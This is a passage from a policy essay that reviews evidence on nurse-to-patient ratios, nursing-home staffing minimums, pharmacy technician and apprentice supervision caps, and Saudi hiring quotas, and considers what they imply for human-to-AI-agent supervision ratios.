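Economists disagree about what the ratios did to nurses' pay. Mark, Harless and Spetz found that wages for registered nurses rose more in California's cities than in states without ratios, as California Healthline's *Wages Jumped After California Nurse-to-Patient Ratios Kicked In* reported. Raja puts their estimates at 5% to 7.8%, depending on the survey. Munnich found a rise of 4.3% in one survey and no significant change in another. Harless compared nurses with workers in four other occupations in the same cities and found an increase of about 4.3%.

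Raja, by contrast, found that registered nurses' wages fell by 3.3% at understaffed hospitals relative to the others. This contradicts the earlier studies less than it seems to, because she compared hospitals within California, so her estimate leaves out any increase they all shared. If the mandate raised nurses' pay by 4% at every hospital, but the understaffed ones hired many beginners, average pay at those hospitals could still have risen by a little under 1%.

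She attributes the relative fall to these beginners. They would explain all of it if the nurses already on staff had earned 42% more than the new ones. That is plausible, since the gap between entry-level pay and pay after 20 years averaged 52% in the union contracts she examined. National survey data also fit her account, as California's hospital nurses became younger relative to those in other states. The share under 35 fell from 34% to 28% in California after the mandate, but from 39% to 26% in other states.

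Wages also fell by 2.8% in intensive care, even though it had no new ratio to meet. The fall was not statistically significant. It could be because hospitals rotated new nurses through several units, but Raja had no data on individual nurses' pay to check this.

She also compared California with other states and found that nurses' annual earnings in California rose by 7.1% between 2000 and 2004, while their hourly wage rose by 1.4%, so most of the increase in earnings came from longer hours. She warns that pay in California was already on a different path before the law, which weakens this comparison.

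Wing, Chen and Richards (2018), in *Direct and Indirect Consequences of Legislating Labor Demand in the Hospital Sector*, found a clearer and longer-lasting wage rise. Clinics and other employers outside hospitals raised pay even more than hospitals did. They think hospital work had become less exhausting, so hospitals no longer had to pay extra for it and other employers lost the advantage of offering easier work. Most of these results fit a modest statewide wage increase, perhaps a few percent.

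Hospitals also used less qualified nurses to meet the ratio. California's law counts both registered nurses, who usually train for two to four years, and licensed vocational nurses, who can qualify in one. In 2000, registered nurses earned 63% more per hour than vocational nurses. Of the added nursing time in Raja's study, about 39 minutes came from registered nurses and 22 from vocational nurses (she estimated these separately, so they do not add up to 58). Vocational nurses had provided 13% of nursing hours at the typical hospital before the law, but more than a third of the added time.

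Understaffed hospitals used vocational nurses for some of the extra hours, which is a mild form of skill dilution. But California Healthline's *California Hospitals Added RNs in Response to Nurse Staffing Law* described a study by McHugh, which found that hospitals in general met the mandate mainly with registered nurses and that California's overall skill mix improved. *Impact of Nurse Staffing Mandates on Safety-Net Hospitals*, by McHugh, Brooks Carthon and colleagues, found no reduction in skill mix even at hospitals that treat many poor patients, which had seemed the most likely to economize.

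Employing younger and less qualified nurses made the mandate less expensive than it would otherwise have been. Nurses' pay was about 80% of the ward's wage bill, excluding physicians, so 21% more nursing time at the old average wage would have raised the bill by about 17%, but it rose by 9%. The small reduction in aides' hours may also explain a little of the difference.

### Whether patients benefited

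The first studies of patient outcomes found little clear improvement. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, confirmed that staffing rose at hospitals that had been below the standard, but patient outcomes there did not improve more than at other hospitals. Mark and colleagues (2013), in *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation*, compared California with 12 other states from 2000 to 2006 and found mixed results. Fewer patients died after developing a treatable complication in some California hospitals, but more patients caught infections from their medical care in some. Rates of respiratory failure and of sepsis after surgery did not change significantly.

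These results were puzzling, because other research had found that patients do better with more nursing time. Raja argues that the early studies stopped too soon. They covered 2004 to 2006, when many of the additional nurses were new to their wards. In her data, heart-attack patients at understaffed hospitals went home 2.6% sooner in the first year, which could have been chance, but 6.9% sooner by the third. Bartel and colleagues had earlier found that nurses become more effective as they gain experience on a particular ward, and their estimates imply a similar pattern.

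Stays can also get shorter because a hospital that has closed beds has a reason to send patients home early. Patients discharged too soon tend to come back, so Raja checked readmissions within 30 days. She found no significant change, which suggests that the patients did recover faster. She also found no significant change in hospital deaths, but she had not expected one, because heart-attack patients who die in hospital mostly die in intensive care, which the new ratios did not affect.

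This is reasonable evidence of a benefit, but it covers only one condition. Raja did not track the infections and complications that the early studies did, so it remains unclear whether those improved after 2006 as the new nurses gained experience.

The strongest favorable result comes from Australia. In 2016, Queensland required selected public hospitals to have one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night, according to the Hartmann Science Center. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients, before the ratios and two years after. The data covered nearly half a million patients.

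The odds that a patient died within 30 days fell by 11% in hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, though that rise could be due to chance. Readmissions within a week rose in the comparison hospitals but not in those with ratios, where stays also shortened by about 5% more. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. McHugh and colleagues estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

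The government chose which hospitals would have ratios, and with only one measurement before the change, the study could not show that the two groups of hospitals had been following the same trend. Its staffing figures came from a survey of nurses and were reliable for only 36 of the 55 hospitals. The gains also came within two years, faster than Raja's account of nurses learning on the job would predict. Even so, a fall in deaths among this many patients is hard to dismiss, and California's studies do not contradict it, because they measured different outcomes in hospitals that had to meet a looser daytime ratio.

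### Nursing homes

Rules for nursing homes usually set a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day. Aides do much of the hands-on care, and many of these rules count an aide's hour the same as a nurse's. Owners who have to add hours can therefore add aide hours, which cost less.

Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied rule changes in California and Ohio and found that total nursing hours per resident rose by 5% on average. But the ratio of professional nurses to aides fell, and homes cut staff outside direct care, whom the rules did not count. Residents still seem to have benefited, since inspectors issued fewer citations for severe deficiencies and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved.

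*Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, a national study of nursing homes from 1996 to 2005, shows that raising the minimum for licensed nurses by half an hour per resident per day improved the quality of care by 25%. A higher minimum for direct-care staff had no significant effect, possibly because homes found ways around it.

Matsudaira (2014), in *Monopsony in the Low-Wage Labor Market?*, found that nursing homes that fell short of a new state staffing standard hired more nurse aides without raising pay relative to their competitors. The rule therefore created jobs at the going wage, which helps people looking for such jobs more than it helps current aides.

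Nursing homes complied less well with staffing minimums than California's hospitals did. In 2018 California raised its nursing-home minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours per resident per day and added a separate minimum of 2.4 hours for certified aides. Bowblis and Brunt found that aide hours rose by 6.5% and total hours by 4.8%, compared with neighboring states (*Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, 2024). Only about 70% of homes met the new requirement for aides, and about 90% met the total. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, cites a federal finding that more than half of American nursing homes broke the existing national standard on at least one day in 2018.

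In 2024 the federal government tried to set a stricter national minimum. The rule required a registered nurse on site at all times and 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, according to GIV Healthcare's *CMS repeals 2024 nursing home staffing mandate*. Republican-led states and industry groups sued, calling the rule an existential threat to nursing homes, as Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reported. Congress then barred the health department from enforcing the main provisions until September 30, 2034, and in December 2025 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, withdrew them in *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025).

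Three months after the repeal, Werner, Chen and colleagues published a study of state nursing-home mandates from 2010 to 2023. They found that the mandates raised staffing with minimal effect on finances and closures, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. This weakens the industry's warning but does not refute it, because most states set their minimums below the federal one. The Economic Policy Institute counted 29 states that required fewer than 3.5 hours and 15 that had no such standard. Senator Ron Wyden has introduced a bill to restore the federal requirements, which the industry and Republicans oppose.

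### What carries over to machines

Hospitals responded to the ratio mainly by hiring nurses because they had few legal alternatives. California specifies which tasks each licensed occupation may perform, so hospitals could not meet the rule by counting aides as nurses. They could use vocational nurses for up to half of the required hours, but only under supervision. Raja warns that employers may find more substitutes in states with looser rules, and evidence from nursing homes supports that.

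People who supervise AI agents generally need no license, so a firm could meet a ratio with unlicensed staff, as a nursing home can when its mandate lets it count any aide. A legislature that wanted qualified supervisors would first have to create a qualification. The hospital evidence suggests that it would also need to specify what supervisors must do, because a firm could otherwise count managers who never look at an agent's work.

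California's rule was also mild compared with some proposals for machines. It raised nursing time at understaffed hospitals by about a fifth, whereas going from one human per 40 agents to one per five would give each agent eight times as much supervision. Hospitals responded to California's smaller increase by cutting beds by 14%. A firm can shut down agents more easily than a hospital can cut beds, and it can restart them after an inspection.

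The benefits to patients are the hardest result to transfer to human-to-machine ratios. An additional nurse provides more care directly by giving medication, noticing that a patient is getting worse and explaining what to do after going home. Adding a supervisor mostly means that another person watches agents work, which helps only when that person catches a mistake or steps in for an agent that is stuck.

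## Limits on pharmacy technicians and apprentices: comparisons across states and provinces

Supervision caps are the older staffing rules closest in form to a ratio on AI agents, because an employer can comply without hiring anyone. Many US states cap the number of technicians per pharmacist, and many states and Canadian provinces cap the number of apprentices per qualified tradesperson.

The evidence on these caps is much weaker than the evidence on nurse ratios. Most of it compares places with different rules, but those places also differ in wages, unions and demand for labor. Raja and others isolated the effects of California's nurse ratios, but no published study appears to have isolated how a change in a state's limit on pharmacy technicians affected errors, jobs or pay.

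### How states count technicians

Pharmacy technicians do routine work, such as counting pills, keeping records and filing insurance claims, under a pharmacist's supervision. Broughel and Yatsyshina (2021) compiled every state's limits in *Pharmacy Technician Ratio Requirements* for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. In 2020, 22 states had no limit, up from 18 in 2016. Seven had a basic limit of two technicians per pharmacist, 18 allowed three or four, and three allowed more.

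Between those years, nine states relaxed their limits and four (Idaho, Utah, Washington and Wisconsin) removed them. Only Tennessee seemed to become stricter, but this may be an error in the 2016 figures. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacist-Technician Ratios Require More Evaluation*, which summarized a commentary from late 2014, described Tennessee's supposedly new rule as already in force. States have continued to loosen their limits since. NACDS (2025), the lobby for chain drug stores, counted 24 states and the District of Columbia without a limit.

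The basic number often matters less than the exceptions, as these rules from 2020 show.

| State | Basic limit | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 1:2 | 1:3 if one technician is certified, or for sterile compounding |
| North Carolina | 1:2 | More with the pharmacy board's approval, if each extra technician is certified |
| New York | 1:2 | 1:4 for tasks that do not require a license |
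| North Dakota | 1:4 | 1:5 in closed-door pharmacies, which do not deal directly with patients |
| Colorado | 1:6 | Most must be certified if more than three are on duty |
| Indiana | 1:6 | Interns and trainees count toward the limit |
| Florida | 1:1 | 1:3 for sterile compounding, 1:6 for other work, 1:8 at sites that do not dispense drugs |

An exception for certified technicians guards against skill dilution, since a pharmacy can have more technicians only if some of them are better trained. Florida's 1:8 rule reflects the lower risk at a site that hands no drugs to patients. New York's rule depends on the task, so the same employee could fall under different limits on the same day. An inspector there has to check what each person is doing as well as count the staff. A ratio on AI agents that exempted low-risk tasks would create the same problem, and a firm can change an agent's task much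 faster than a pharmacy can change a technician's.

The exceptions also make states hard to compare. Florida could count as one of the strictest or loosest states, depending on whether a researcher uses its basic limit or its exceptions. Broughel and Yatsyshina list California as a 1:2 state, although a California pharmacist working alone could have only one technician at the time. A study that gave each state a single number would misclassify some, and those errors would tend to hide any real effect of the rules.

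### Why California loosened its limit

Until the end of 2025, a California community pharmacy with one pharmacist on duty could have only one technician doing ordinary dispensing work, plus two more for each additional pharmacist. California State Board of Pharmacy (2025) lists four failed bills from 2017 to 2024 that would have raised the limit to as many as six. Opponents feared that pharmacies would replace pharmacists with technicians. The 2019 bill would have allowed three technicians only if the employer and the pharmacists' union agreed, which would have given the union something to bargain with, much as in Bridgman's model of work rules.

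The fear that looser caps will reduce pharmacists' work is reasonable for large pharmacies. Suppose a pharmacist costs $70 an hour, a technician costs $25, and a store needs four people. Under the old rule, the store needed at least two pharmacists, so its staff cost $190 an hour. If the law allows three technicians per pharmacist, the store can use one pharmacist and three technicians for $145, which saves 24% but takes a shift from a pharmacist. A store with only one pharmacist on duty cannot remove that pharmacist, because technicians cannot do their work without one. A looser cap just lets that store add technicians.

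The cap was supposed to protect pharmacists, but those who answered a survey about it wanted a somewhat looser rule. In March 2024 the California State Board of Pharmacy surveyed the state's licensed pharmacists and received more than 4,510 responses, equal to about 9% of them. The board reported that managers and non-managers agreed that one technician was not the right limit for outpatient pharmacies, and that most respondents favored two. The survey was voluntary, so respondents may not be typical.

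The legislature changed the limit in AB 1503, a bill that also renewed the board's authority. As of July 2025, the bill allowed four technicians per pharmacist. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development (2025) recorded an objection from the United Nurses Associations of California/Union of Health Care Professionals, which said that pharmacists were already overworked and that monitoring four technicians would greatly increase the risk of serious medication errors. The chain stores replied that more technicians would reduce waiting times and free pharmacists for work that needed their training.

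According to the California Legislature's summary, the final amendments reduced the limit to three and removed a requirement that chains schedule overlapping pharmacists when they offer services other than dispensing and vaccination. That requirement would have protected pharmacists' shifts more directly than the cap does. By September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed no opponents of the bill, and Governor Newsom signed it on October 1.

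Senate staff described the higher limit as a response to insufficient pharmacy staffing. Unions and pharmacists who defended the cap were also worried about understaffing, but a cap is a poor remedy. The old rule set no minimum staff for a pharmacy filling 400 prescriptions a day. A chain could comply with one pharmacist and one technician however long the line was, but could not add a second technician without paying for a second pharmacist. Pharmacists who fear understaffing need a minimum staffing level tied to the number of prescriptions.

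California requires chain pharmacies to have at least one clerk or technician fully dedicated to pharmacy work. The pharmacist can waive this minimum in writing, and it does not apply before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m. Most pharmacies that average fewer than 75 prescriptions a day are also exempt. Enforcement has been difficult. The Senate committee reported that the board had received allegations that pharmacies were breaking a 2018 law, known as No Pharmacist Left Alone, and other operating rules. The board asked for access to staffing schedules and job descriptions to check compliance.

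### Letting the pharmacist choose the number

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1503* (2025), the pharmacist-in-charge, who is legally responsible for the pharmacy's compliance, decides how many technicians each pharmacist supervises, up to a new limit of three. Nobody else may interfere with that decision. Clerical staff do not count toward the limit, and the limit does not apply to care for hospital inpatients, prisoners and some other groups.

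An individual pharmacist may also refuse to supervise a second technician if this would interfere with their own work, and the employer may not punish a refusal made in good faith. But the law does not mention refusing a third technician. The clause was probably written when the limit was two, and it leaves unclear what a pharmacist who can manage two technicians but not three should do.

Washington State went further and abolished its 1:3 limit in 2019. It left the number to the responsible pharmacy manager, who must ensure that the pharmacists on duty can supervise the technicians satisfactorily. According to Broughel and Yatsyshina, the state commission that reviewed the old limit found it "arbitrary" to set ratios based simply on the type of pharmacy.

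Letting pharmacists decide how many technicians to supervise makes sense if the right number changes from day to day. Three technicians may be easy to supervise while they restock shelves but too many while they prepare unfamiliar drugs. However, the pharmacist works for the company that wants to save money. California's board has investigated cases in which pharmacists said they would have dispensed a drug but the pharmacy's computer system would not let them. If a company can override a pharmacist's judgment about a patient, it can probably also pressure a pharmacist about staffing, whatever the law says. A legal maximum limits how many technicians the company can press a pharmacist to supervise.

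Many pharmacies may not reach the new maximum for some time. California licenses about 65,700 technicians and 50,700 pharmacists, or 1.3 technicians per pharmacist. Giving every pharmacist three technicians would take more than 150,000. These figures include hospital staff and people who hold a license without using it, so they are a poor guide to staffing at any one store. But retailers' groups told the Senate that California technicians need at least 240 hours of instruction and must pass a national exam, so chains cannot hire large numbers at once.

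### Errors, workload and wages

The most relevant study of errors measured workload instead of technician ratios. *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (Malone, Abarca and colleagues, 2007) combined a survey of community pharmacies in 18 metropolitan areas with insurance claims to identify prescriptions that could interact dangerously with another drug the patient was taking. Pharmacies dispensed more of these combinations when they filled more prescriptions per pharmacist-hour.

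This could be an argument against a looser cap, since a pharmacy that adds technicians can fill more prescriptions per pharmacist, or for one, if the technicians take over tasks that distract the pharmacist from checking for interactions. Pharmacy Times reported that the study also linked higher total staffing to more frequent dangerous drug combinations, probably because busy pharmacies have both more staff and more errors. Correlations of this kind are therefore weak evidence for or against a looser cap.

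In a national survey released in 2022 and cited by UConn (2025), nearly 75% of pharmacists felt they did not have enough time to do their clinical work safely. *Safe Staffing Standards for Pharmacy Technicians in Hospital Settings*, a review, concluded that smaller technician teams were more prone to medication errors and stress. That favors having more technicians, but the review concerns hospitals, which many caps exempt or treat differently.

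Surveys of pharmacists' views on patient safety are not a reliable measure of how safe patients are. *An analysis of pharmacists' workplace patient safety perceptions across practice setting* found that pharmacists in independent stores had very little concern about safety, especially compared with those at chains. Yet in a *Chicago Tribune* investigation that the study cites, independent pharmacies failed more often than chains to warn patients or call the prescriber about a dangerous drug interaction.

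Broughel and Yatsyshina argue for deregulation. They say a cap raises the cost of care because technicians earn much less than pharmacists, and may lower quality by making pharmacists do routine tasks that leave less time for patients. They ask whether states regulate how many nurses or medical assistants a doctor can oversee, and suggest that pharmacists deserve the same autonomy. They also argue that states without a limit do not appear to be less safe. The Mercatus Center says in a shorter brief that fears about looser ratios "have not materialized".

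The argument about cost is sound, but the argument about safety is weaker because nobody has collected the data that would show harm. Adams and Adams (2021), in *Does Increased State Pharmacy Regulatory Burden Lead to Better Public Safety Outcomes?*, looked for ways to compare safety between states and found that the existing data were limited. Disciplinary records show action against about half a percent of licensees a year, for anything from stealing drugs to missing a training course, and states differ in whether they discipline pharmacists for minor errors.

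Adams and Adams also compared ten western states by the number of words in their pharmacy regulations. States with longer regulations had more federal enforcement actions over compounded drugs, more opioids per person and more pharmacy robberies. Adams and Adams did not claim that the regulations caused these outcomes, and a comparison of word counts in ten states could not show that. They concluded only that they had found no sign of worse outcomes in the less regulated states. They recommended that legislators prefer less regulation until there is compelling evidence for more.

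That default is reasonable if errors are rare, but errors are much more common than discipline. In fiscal year 2020–21, California's board opened 521 investigations into alleged prescription errors, 367 of which indicated patient harm, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *California expands no pharmacist left alone pharmacy staffing requirements*. Those figures include only reported cases. Technicians' mistakes that a pharmacist catches, or that no patient notices, appear in no public record.

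At least seven states loosened or suspended their limits during the pandemic in 2020, including Massachusetts, which suspended its 1:4 limit, and Indiana, which went from 1:6 to 1:8. Broughel and Yatsyshina say that patients did not seem to face greater risks afterward, but they give no error rates. Researchers could test the limits by comparing outcomes before and after these changes, but they would have to separate the effects of the looser limits from those of everything else that changed in pharmacies that year.

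California may provide a better test. It tripled the limit for pharmacists working alone, and it requires community pharmacies to report every medication error within 14 days of discovering it. The individual reports are confidential, but the law allows the board to publish summaries without names. Researchers could compare pharmacies that added technicians with those that did not, although pharmacies that take reporting seriously will seem to make more errors than those that ignore it.

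Evidence on technicians' pay is even thinner, and no known study has estimated how a cap affects what technicians or pharmacists earn. Urick, Mattingly and Mattingly (2020), in *Relationship between regulatory barriers to entry and pharmacy technician wages*, set out to compare wages with changes in states' education and training requirements. A training requirement tends to raise technicians' pay by reducing the number of people who can become technicians, while a cap tends to lower it by reducing the number that pharmacies can use. Many states have both, so a simple comparison of wages between states would not isolate the effect of either.

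### Whether the work moved elsewhere

A pharmacy chain could avoid one state's limit by filling prescriptions in another and mailing them. Much of the work has moved. California's board says insurers increasingly require patients to use mail-order pharmacies, most of them outside the state, or charge them more if they refuse. Over three years, closures of chain pharmacies in California more than doubled, and the number of licensed pharmacies fell by 7%.

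There is no good evidence that technician limits caused this. The board blames insurers and market forces, and mail-order pharmacies have other advantages, such as large automated warehouses and cheaper premises. Nobody seems to have tested whether pharmacies moved work out of states with strict limits faster than out of states with lenient ones.

States seem to consider that pharmacies might move when they write their rules. The loosest limits often apply to sites that never see a patient and could operate anywhere, such as North Dakota's closed-door pharmacies. California's board asked for the power to set separate limits for closed-door pharmacies and for central-fill pharmacies, which prepare prescriptions for other stores to hand out. One reason to treat these sites differently is that they pose less risk to patients, but a looser limit also removes a reason for them to leave the state.

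AB 1503 regulates pharmacy work that has moved out of California but still serves Californians. According to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *The Script* (2026), since July 1, 2026, an out-of-state pharmacy that wants to obtain or renew a California license must follow all of the state's pharmacy laws. It must also employ a California-licensed pharmacist with authority over matters that include staffing. These rules seem to extend the 1:3 limit to the work such a pharmacy does for Californians. The board can inspect the pharmacy at the pharmacy's expense and fine a mail-order company up to $100,000. Because the pills have to arrive at a California address, the state has something to regulate. To do the same for AI agents, a state would have to license companies that serve its residents from elsewhere.

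During the pandemic, California temporarily allowed technicians to enter prescriptions from outside the pharmacy while a pharmacist supervised them by video or other technology. That permission expired for community pharmacies, but the board has since started writing rules to allow this again. If technicians and pharmacists no longer need to be in the same room, inspectors will have to check the 1:3 limit from login records instead of by looking behind the counter.

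### Apprentice ratios in the skilled trades

An apprentice learns a trade by working under a journeyperson, someone already qualified in it. Many governments limit how many apprentices a firm may have for each journeyperson. These limits are often much stricter than those on pharmacy technicians and can require several journeypersons for each apprentice. Connecticut, for example, has long required firms in trades such as electrical work and plumbing to have one licensed worker for each of the first three apprentices, and three more for each additional apprentice.

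Supporters defend these ratios on grounds of training and safety. An apprentice who shares a journeyperson with four others may spend years carrying materials and learn little, while the employer gets cheap labor. Research at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto has found that people in their first month in a job have about three times the risk of a lost-time injury of those with more than a year's experience. Close supervision would plausibly prevent some of these injuries.

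Neither argument shows what the number should be. A company-wide ratio also doesn't ensure that anyone is working beside the apprentice, since the journeypersons may be at another site. US federal regulations address this by requiring each registered apprenticeship program to state whether its ratio applies to the job site, workforce, department or plant. The ratio must be consistent with proper supervision, training and safety, and also with "continuity of employment", a concern about jobs.

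A strict ratio can limit the size of a trade. If a trade has 300 journeypersons and employers need three of them for each apprentice, it can train at most 100 apprentices at a time. If an apprenticeship lasts four years, about 25 apprentices finish each year, and if half of those qualify, the trade gains 12 or 13 journeypersons. If careers last 35 years, about nine journeypersons retire each year, so the trade can still grow slowly. But many firms train nobody. If the firms that take apprentices employ only half of the journeypersons, the trade gains about six a year, fewer than retire, and shrinks.

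*Access Denied* (Brydon and Dachis 2013) is a study for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank that generally favors markets. It compared the same trades across provinces with different ratios, for example electricians in a strict province with electricians in a lenient one. It found that stricter limits on hiring apprentices were associated with fewer people working in the trade.

This is better evidence than exists for pharmacies, because comparing many trades in several provinces makes it easier to separate the ratio's effect from that of a province's economy. But it still compares places, which may differ for reasons other than the ratio. A province where a trade is booming may loosen its ratio because employers are short of workers, and the trade would then be larger there even if the ratio had no effect. A strong union might both win a strict ratio and discourage hiring in other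 ways.

In late 2018, Ontario replaced its ratios for more than 30 trades with a single limit of one apprentice per journeyperson. Under the old ratios, larger firms in some trades needed about three journeypersons for each additional apprentice. The provincial government reported about 27,300 new apprenticeship registrations in 2022–23, 24% more than a year earlier.

Critics of strict ratios would expect this increase, but other changes could explain it. The pandemic had depressed registrations, so some of the growth was a recovery. Ontario was also paying employers to train apprentices, and it had replaced the body that regulated the trades. Registrations are also a poor measure of success. The province's auditor general reported in 2016 that fewer than half of those who started an apprenticeship finished it. If firms took on more apprentices and trained them less well, registrations would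 rise while the number who qualified stayed the same.

Accident data to test the safety argument are also missing, and no published study appears to have compared injury rates among Ontario's apprentices before and after the change. Researchers would need the hours apprentices worked, by trade and firm size, because injuries would rise with the number of apprentices even if each one was as safe as before. They would also want to compare large firms, which the old ratios had limited most, with small ones.

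### Pay rules and tax credits that use the ratio

A government can enforce an apprentice ratio through wages instead of a ban. On federally funded construction in the United States, contractors must pay the prevailing local wage, but they may pay registered apprentices less as long as they stay within the program's ratio. A contractor with too many apprentices on site must pay the extra ones the full wage for the work they do. This removes the reason to use extra apprentices as cheap labor but still lets contractors train them.

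The clean-energy tax credits that Congress passed in 2022 combined a minimum share of apprentice labor with a cap on it. A developer of a large project gets a credit five times the basic rate if it meets wage and apprenticeship conditions. For projects that began construction in 2024 or later, apprentices must do at least 15% of the construction hours, within the ratio set by their program or state. Apprentices can do at most about 25% of the hours if that ratio requires three journeypersons per apprentice, but only about 17% if it requires five, which leaves a contractor very little room above the 15% minimum.

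Because contractors might not find enough apprentices, Congress lets a developer keep the full credit if it asked a registered program for apprentices and the program refused or didn't reply within five business days. This good-faith exception is fair to developers in states with few apprentices, but it also lets a project meet the condition without training anyone. A developer that otherwise misses the target can keep the full credit by paying $50 for each missing hour, or $500 if it intentionally disregarded the rule. In 2025 Congress cut short the credits for wind and solar projects, which leaves less time to find out whether the condition increased the number of apprentices who qualify.

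### Who gains and who loses

A supervision cap most clearly helps workers who are already qualified. Each additional junior requires more of their time, which raises demand for them, and a strict apprentice ratio also limits how many new competitors can qualify. The cap hurts would-be technicians and apprentices whom no employer has room to take on. It probably hurts customers too, through higher prices, unless closer supervision prevents enough mistakes to make up for them.

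People shut out by a cap are hard to identify and seldom appear at hearings. The rules also tend to come from institutions in which fully qualified workers have more say than technicians or apprentices. Seven of the 13 members of California's pharmacy board are pharmacists, and no seat is reserved for a technician, although the board licenses more technicians than pharmacists. AB 1503 created a committee that will include four technicians, but the committee can only give advice. This doesn't prove that caps exist to protect incumbents. California's pharmacists asked for a looser cap because having too little help made their own work harder.

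An AI agent never qualifies as a supervisor, so a ratio on agents would not restrict entry to an occupation the way an apprentice ratio does. It could create jobs for beginners if the law let them supervise agents. But a legislature worried about safety would probably require experienced supervisors, as pharmacy and apprenticeship laws do. The new jobs would then go to people who had learned the work before agents took it over. Beginners would need another way to gain that experience, and a rule that counts only agents and supervisors gives firms no reason to provide it.

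## Quotas and size thresholds: how firms avoid headcount rules

Nobody keeps good records of how pharmacies or builders get around a supervision cap. Evasion of hiring quotas and size thresholds is easier to measure, because tax offices and social insurance funds often hold separate records of the same workers. A researcher can compare the headcount a firm declares with the number of people it pays, or count how many firms stop growing just below the size at which a rule applies.

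These rules do not involve machines, but firms could avoid a human-to-machine ratio in many of the same ways.

### Saudi Arabia's hiring quotas

In June 2011 Saudi Arabia introduced Nitaqat ("bands"), a program that required private firms with ten or more employees to fill a minimum share of their jobs with Saudi citizens. Foreigners then held about 90% of private jobs outside the oil industry, and roughly three-quarters of firms employed no Saudis. *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (Peck 2017) used the labor ministry's weekly records to study the program's first 16 months.

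The quota depended on a firm's industry and size. A construction firm with 50 to 499 employees was in the Red band if fewer than 2% of them were Saudi, Yellow up to 6%, Green up to 28% and Platinum above that. The ministry set the Green cutoff so that slightly more than half of firms fell below it. Red firms could not renew any foreign worker's visa after November 2011, and Yellow firms lost the same right in February 2012. Their foreign employees could also leave for a Green firm without permission. The ministry checked headcounts automatically against visa and social insurance records, so a firm could not simply misstate them.

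Peck first compared firms at slightly different distances from the Green line. Hiring started to rise with a firm's shortfall exactly at that line, as it should if the quota had an effect. Firms just below it hired about one extra Saudi for every four they were short. To estimate totals, Peck used difference-in-differences to compare firms below the line with Green firms of the same industry and size.

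| Outcome, July 2011 to October 2012 | Estimated effect | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi jobs at existing firms | +63,000 | −57,000 to +184,000 |
| Saudi jobs at new firms | +30,000 | +15,000 to +45,000 |
| Foreign workers' jobs at existing firms | −934,000 | −1,143,000 to −724,000 |
| Foreign workers' jobs at new firms | +72,000 | +23,000 to +121,000 |
| Firms that closed | +11,000 | +9,000 to +12,000 |

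Saudis almost certainly gained jobs, given the jump in hiring at the cutoff, but the size of the total gain is uncertain because the confidence interval for existing firms includes zero. The gain was probably much smaller than the 250,000 jobs the ministry claimed for the first year.

Peck estimates that total employment at regulated firms ended about 846,000 lower than it would have been without the program. The shortfall reflects slower growth rather than mass layoffs, since private employment rose from 7.4 million to 8.3 million over the period. For every Saudi job gained, there were about nine fewer jobs for foreign workers. That may overstate the loss, because Green firms could hire foreign workers away from Red ones, and each such move widens the gap between the two groups without eliminating a job.

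The program raised the share of firms that closed from 19% to 28%. The increase came from firms that had no Saudi employees at the start, and Peck found no significant effect among the rest. The first Saudi hire seems to have carried a large fixed cost. Many firms had never recruited Saudis, and the law required separate workspaces and entrances for women. Some firms counted as closed may have survived, since firms also left the data if they shrank below ten employees or registered again under a new number. But Peck found no cluster of firms just under ten employees.

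Most of the missing foreign jobs seem to have resulted from the visa penalties, since firms did not generally cut foreign staff to meet the quota. If a government enforced a ratio on AI agents by suspending firms' right to run them, firms would therefore probably lose many agents for each supervisor they added. Phasing in the penalties more slowly might reduce the damage. Nitaqat's full penalties took effect within 25 weeks for Red firms and 38 for Yellow ones, which Peck thinks made the short-run harm worse.

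### Employees who exist only on paper

The ministry's records showed whether a firm had registered a Saudi, but not whether the person came to work. Peck notes reports that some firms paid Saudis a minimum wage just to register their identity numbers. Her estimates of jobs gained may include some of these "ghost" employees. Some registrations were especially valuable because a disabled Saudi counted as four employees and a former prisoner as two, with this extra weight limited to four people in each group.

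Nobody knows how common ghost employment is. From 2013, a Saudi employee had to earn at least 3,000 riyals a month, about $800, to count toward the quota. Alnahda, a Saudi women's organization, reported that 52% of Saudi private-sector employees in the 2018 social insurance records earned between 3,000 and 3,500 riyals. Ghost employment would produce this cluster, but so would honest employers paying the lowest wage that counted.

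Inspections provide more direct evidence. In the first quarter of 2026, the ministry examined about 91,000 suspected cases and found 13,509 violations involving invalid employment relationships, according to Gulf News' *Inspection teams conducted around 250,000 field visits to private firms*. That is 15% of the suspected cases. The rate among all Saudi employees is probably lower, since the ministry was looking for suspicious cases. The ministry removed the workers from their firms' Nitaqat counts and referred them to a fund that helps people find real jobs.

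According to *Phantom Saudization* (2026), from the business blog Noqta, the penalty for each case is twice the social insurance contributions or 20,000 riyals, whichever is higher. A firm that saves 2,000 riyals a month by registering someone instead of employing them would cover the minimum fine in ten months. Losing its place in the Green band could cost the firm far more than that fine.

### French firms with 49 employees

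A French firm with 50 employees has had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. If these duties are costly, some firms will stop at 49 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost from the number of firms that stopped there, a method called bunching.

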